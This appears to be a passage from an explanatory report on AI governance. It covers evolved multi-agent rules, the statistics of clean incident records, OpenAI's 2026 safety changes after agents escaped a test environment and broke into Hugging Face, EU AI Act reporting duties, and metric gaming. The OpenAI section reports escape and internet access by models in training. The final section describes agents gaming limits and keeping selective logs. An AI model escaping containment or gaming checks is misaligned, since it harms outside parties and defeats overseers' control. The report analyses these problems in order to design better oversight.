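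### Rules that evolve towards a score

Dixon's method adjusts a number inside a fixed rule. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, instead let software rewrite the rules, which are in plain language. Six agents in two teams gather wood, stone and gems on a small grid to complete two building projects. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has contributed least, so at most two survive all 40 turns. The search works like this:

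1. It starts from hostile rules, such as sabotaging the other team.
2. The agents play two games under each candidate constitution.
3. Software scores the games with

$$S=\max(0,\ 0.5P+0.3V-0.2C),$$

where P is the share of the building work completed, V is the share of agents that survive, and C is the frequency of attacks and thefts.

4. A language model sees the rules and their results, and writes a revised version.
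5. Three populations of constitutions develop separately for up to 30 rounds. Every five rounds, the best fifth of each population spreads to the next.

Kumar and colleagues compared the winner with three other constitutions over ten games each. Social actions are mostly messages.

| Constitution | Score | Work completed | Agents surviving | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rules | 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 10.2% |
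| Human-written: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0.9% |

The highest possible score is 0.6. Under the human-written rules, agents often stood idle holding wood while they announced their plans. The evolved constitution's first rule requires agents to immediately deposit any material their team needs, and another limits broadcasts to rich finds.

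The evolved rules seem clearly better at this game. The ten games include the two that the search used to select the rules, which biases the average upwards, but all ten scores were close together. The comparison with Claude is less fair. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, yet the prompt they print describes the game without giving the scoring formula. The prompt also limits agents to carrying one item at a time, a limit that isn't in the environment's specification. Claude had one attempt, whereas the search had up to 30 rounds of feedback.

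Kumar and colleagues chose the score themselves. They checked that the evolved constitution still beat the human-written and hostile ones under 27 sets of weights, but that doesn't show which rules the search would have produced under other weights. The score also omits their own criterion that a society fails if all its survivors belong to one team. A constitution could therefore get the maximum score even if a whole team died under it. Even the evolved rule against fighting is justified on the grounds that avoiding conflict "protects score".

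Whoever writes the score would have much of the real authority over rules that software finds this way. If the operator of the parts marketplace earns a commission, it might score rules by total sales, and the search would favour high limits and few checks. The firms could vote on the winning rule but would choose only among rules that suit the operator. They should therefore vote on the score first, set limits that the search can't cross, and hold back some past incidents from the search so they can use them for a final test of the winning rule.

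### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the marketplace adopts escrow and the next 3,000 orders pass without an incident. If each order independently has a probability p of causing one, the probability of seeing none in n orders is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence comes from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 orders without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a marketplace with 10,000 orders a day could have ten incidents a day. It would need about 30,000 orders without an incident to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. One incident in 3,000 orders would raise the upper limit only to about 1 in 630, so a single incident is less informative than it may feel.

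Real records are usually weaker evidence than this. Copies of one agent that buy from the same few sellers will tend to fail together. A correlation of 0.01 makes 3,000 orders equivalent to about 97 independent ones, which raises the upper limit on the incident rate to about 3%. This uses the formula for correlated votes, which is only a rough guide for rare events. Missed incidents also weaken the record. If the auditing agent catches only 60% of incidents, a clean log of 3,000 independent orders is compatible with an incident rate of about 1 in 600.

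A new model weakens the record further, because the old orders show how a different system behaved. The firms might judge that each old order should count as a tenth of a new one, which would leave the equivalent of 300 orders and an upper bound of 1 in 100. The new model might be safer, but the firms can't tell that from the old record. A reasonable rule would start each new model on a lower limit and raise it once the model has a good record of its own.

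Counting incidents works best for small, frequent losses. If the firms worry that one bad batch of discs could disable the brakes on 100 buses, they can't wait for enough incidents to estimate a rate. They have to work out how it could happen and prevent it, even if their record so far is perfect.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI changed its safety rules after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. It also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on handling severe risks.

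Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not continue the affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI was therefore applying stricter requirements while it was still rewriting the document. This is sensible in an emergency, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's conduct against a written rule.

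Another reason for the changes was that OpenAI had concluded its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, after more tests. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards for any model that reaches the Critical level, even during development. In this case OpenAI was therefore applying an existing rule to new evidence, rather than changing its rules as it did after the break-in.

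OpenAI made all these decisions itself. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can approve or reject them while a board committee oversees the process. The framework does not describe a vote for companies that OpenAI's agents might harm, firms that build on its models, or the agents themselves.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The test is useful but easy to pass, because OpenAI designed the system after it knew what had happened. The replay also provides little information about false alarms.

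On 20 September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection worked on this new incident, but containment had failed again. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and also built a central control that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds.

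By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described frontier training without live internet access, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor that skips the monitoring could train more cheaply, which is a reason to want common rules.

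In October OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. A developer that amends a model's principles still has to find a way to train them in, whereas a marketplace can add a new spending limit to its software in minutes.

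### Duties to monitor and report

A company may keep what it learns from its own incidents to itself. The EU AI Act limits this for high-risk systems. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must monitor their operation and tell the provider about serious incidents.

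Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first.

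These duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk, so in practice they start on the Act's postponed dates, in December 2027 or August 2028. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The four missing deliveries would probably not have to be reported under either rule, because a purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk and an ordinary fraud may not be a serious incident. Even where the 15-day deadline applies, a marketplace with 10,000 orders a day could process 150,000 more before the authority receives a report.

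The firms would therefore need a reporting rule of their own. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) calls for ways to report incidents before they spread into wider failures, and for automated containment that works as fast as the AI systems do. In the marketplace, a firm might have to report any missing delivery worth more than $10,000 within a day, and the operator would then warn the other nine firms. Firms may hesitate to report an incident that makes them look careless, so the operator could keep the reporter's name from competitors and fine firms only for concealing incidents, not for reporting them.

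Legal duties also limit which rules a company can change by itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU Act, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which may go beyond the law. OpenAI can revise its own standards at any time, but it can't change a reporting deadline set by law. Such revisions are normal, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists plans for periodic updates among the features those policies share.

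### Gamed measures, missing records and slow drift

Once a measure determines the rules, people and agents have a reason to improve the measure instead of the result. Suppose the automatic limit rises when fewer than 1% of orders cause a complaint. With ten complaints in 1,000 orders, the rate is exactly 1% and the limit doesn't rise. If the buyers split every honest order in two, the rate falls to about 0.5% and the limit rises, although nobody has become more careful. The firms could instead measure the share of money lost, which splitting doesn't change, and have the auditor use a second measure that doesn't affect the limit.

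Rules are also harder to game when they consider a sequence of actions rather than one action at a time. The system that Kaptein and colleagues describe can take an agent's earlier steps into account, so it could add up linked orders before comparing them with the limit. They don't claim that it would stop an agent that plans around the rules. One idea is to simulate where a series of actions would lead before allowing the next step, but they leave open whether this can be made reliable.

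Selective logs are harder to correct, because investigators can't easily find what nobody recorded. In the marketplace, the buyer and the seller could each keep a signed copy of every order, and numbering the orders consecutively would reveal any that were missing. Complete logs contain prices and other secrets, so Kaptein and colleagues suggest two tiers of access. Auditors would have broad access to a record of actions and rule decisions, but only people investigating an incident could see the full content.

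Outsiders can also examine the records where the company keeps them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors can notice gaps in a log if they are allowed to ask for more than the company first offers and to publish the fact that it refused.

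Drift can happen without dishonesty. If the automatic limit rises by 2% after every week without a complaint, it doubles in 35 weeks without any firm voting for the new figure. An agent's conduct can drift in the same way, with each action close enough to the last to be accepted. Kaptein and colleagues propose tracking an agent's behaviour over many tasks and comparing it with a baseline. The baseline has to stay fixed, since a comparison with last week would miss a slow change. It will eventually go out of date as prices and models change. Resetting it should then require a vote of the firms, because a new baseline can make months of drift look normal.
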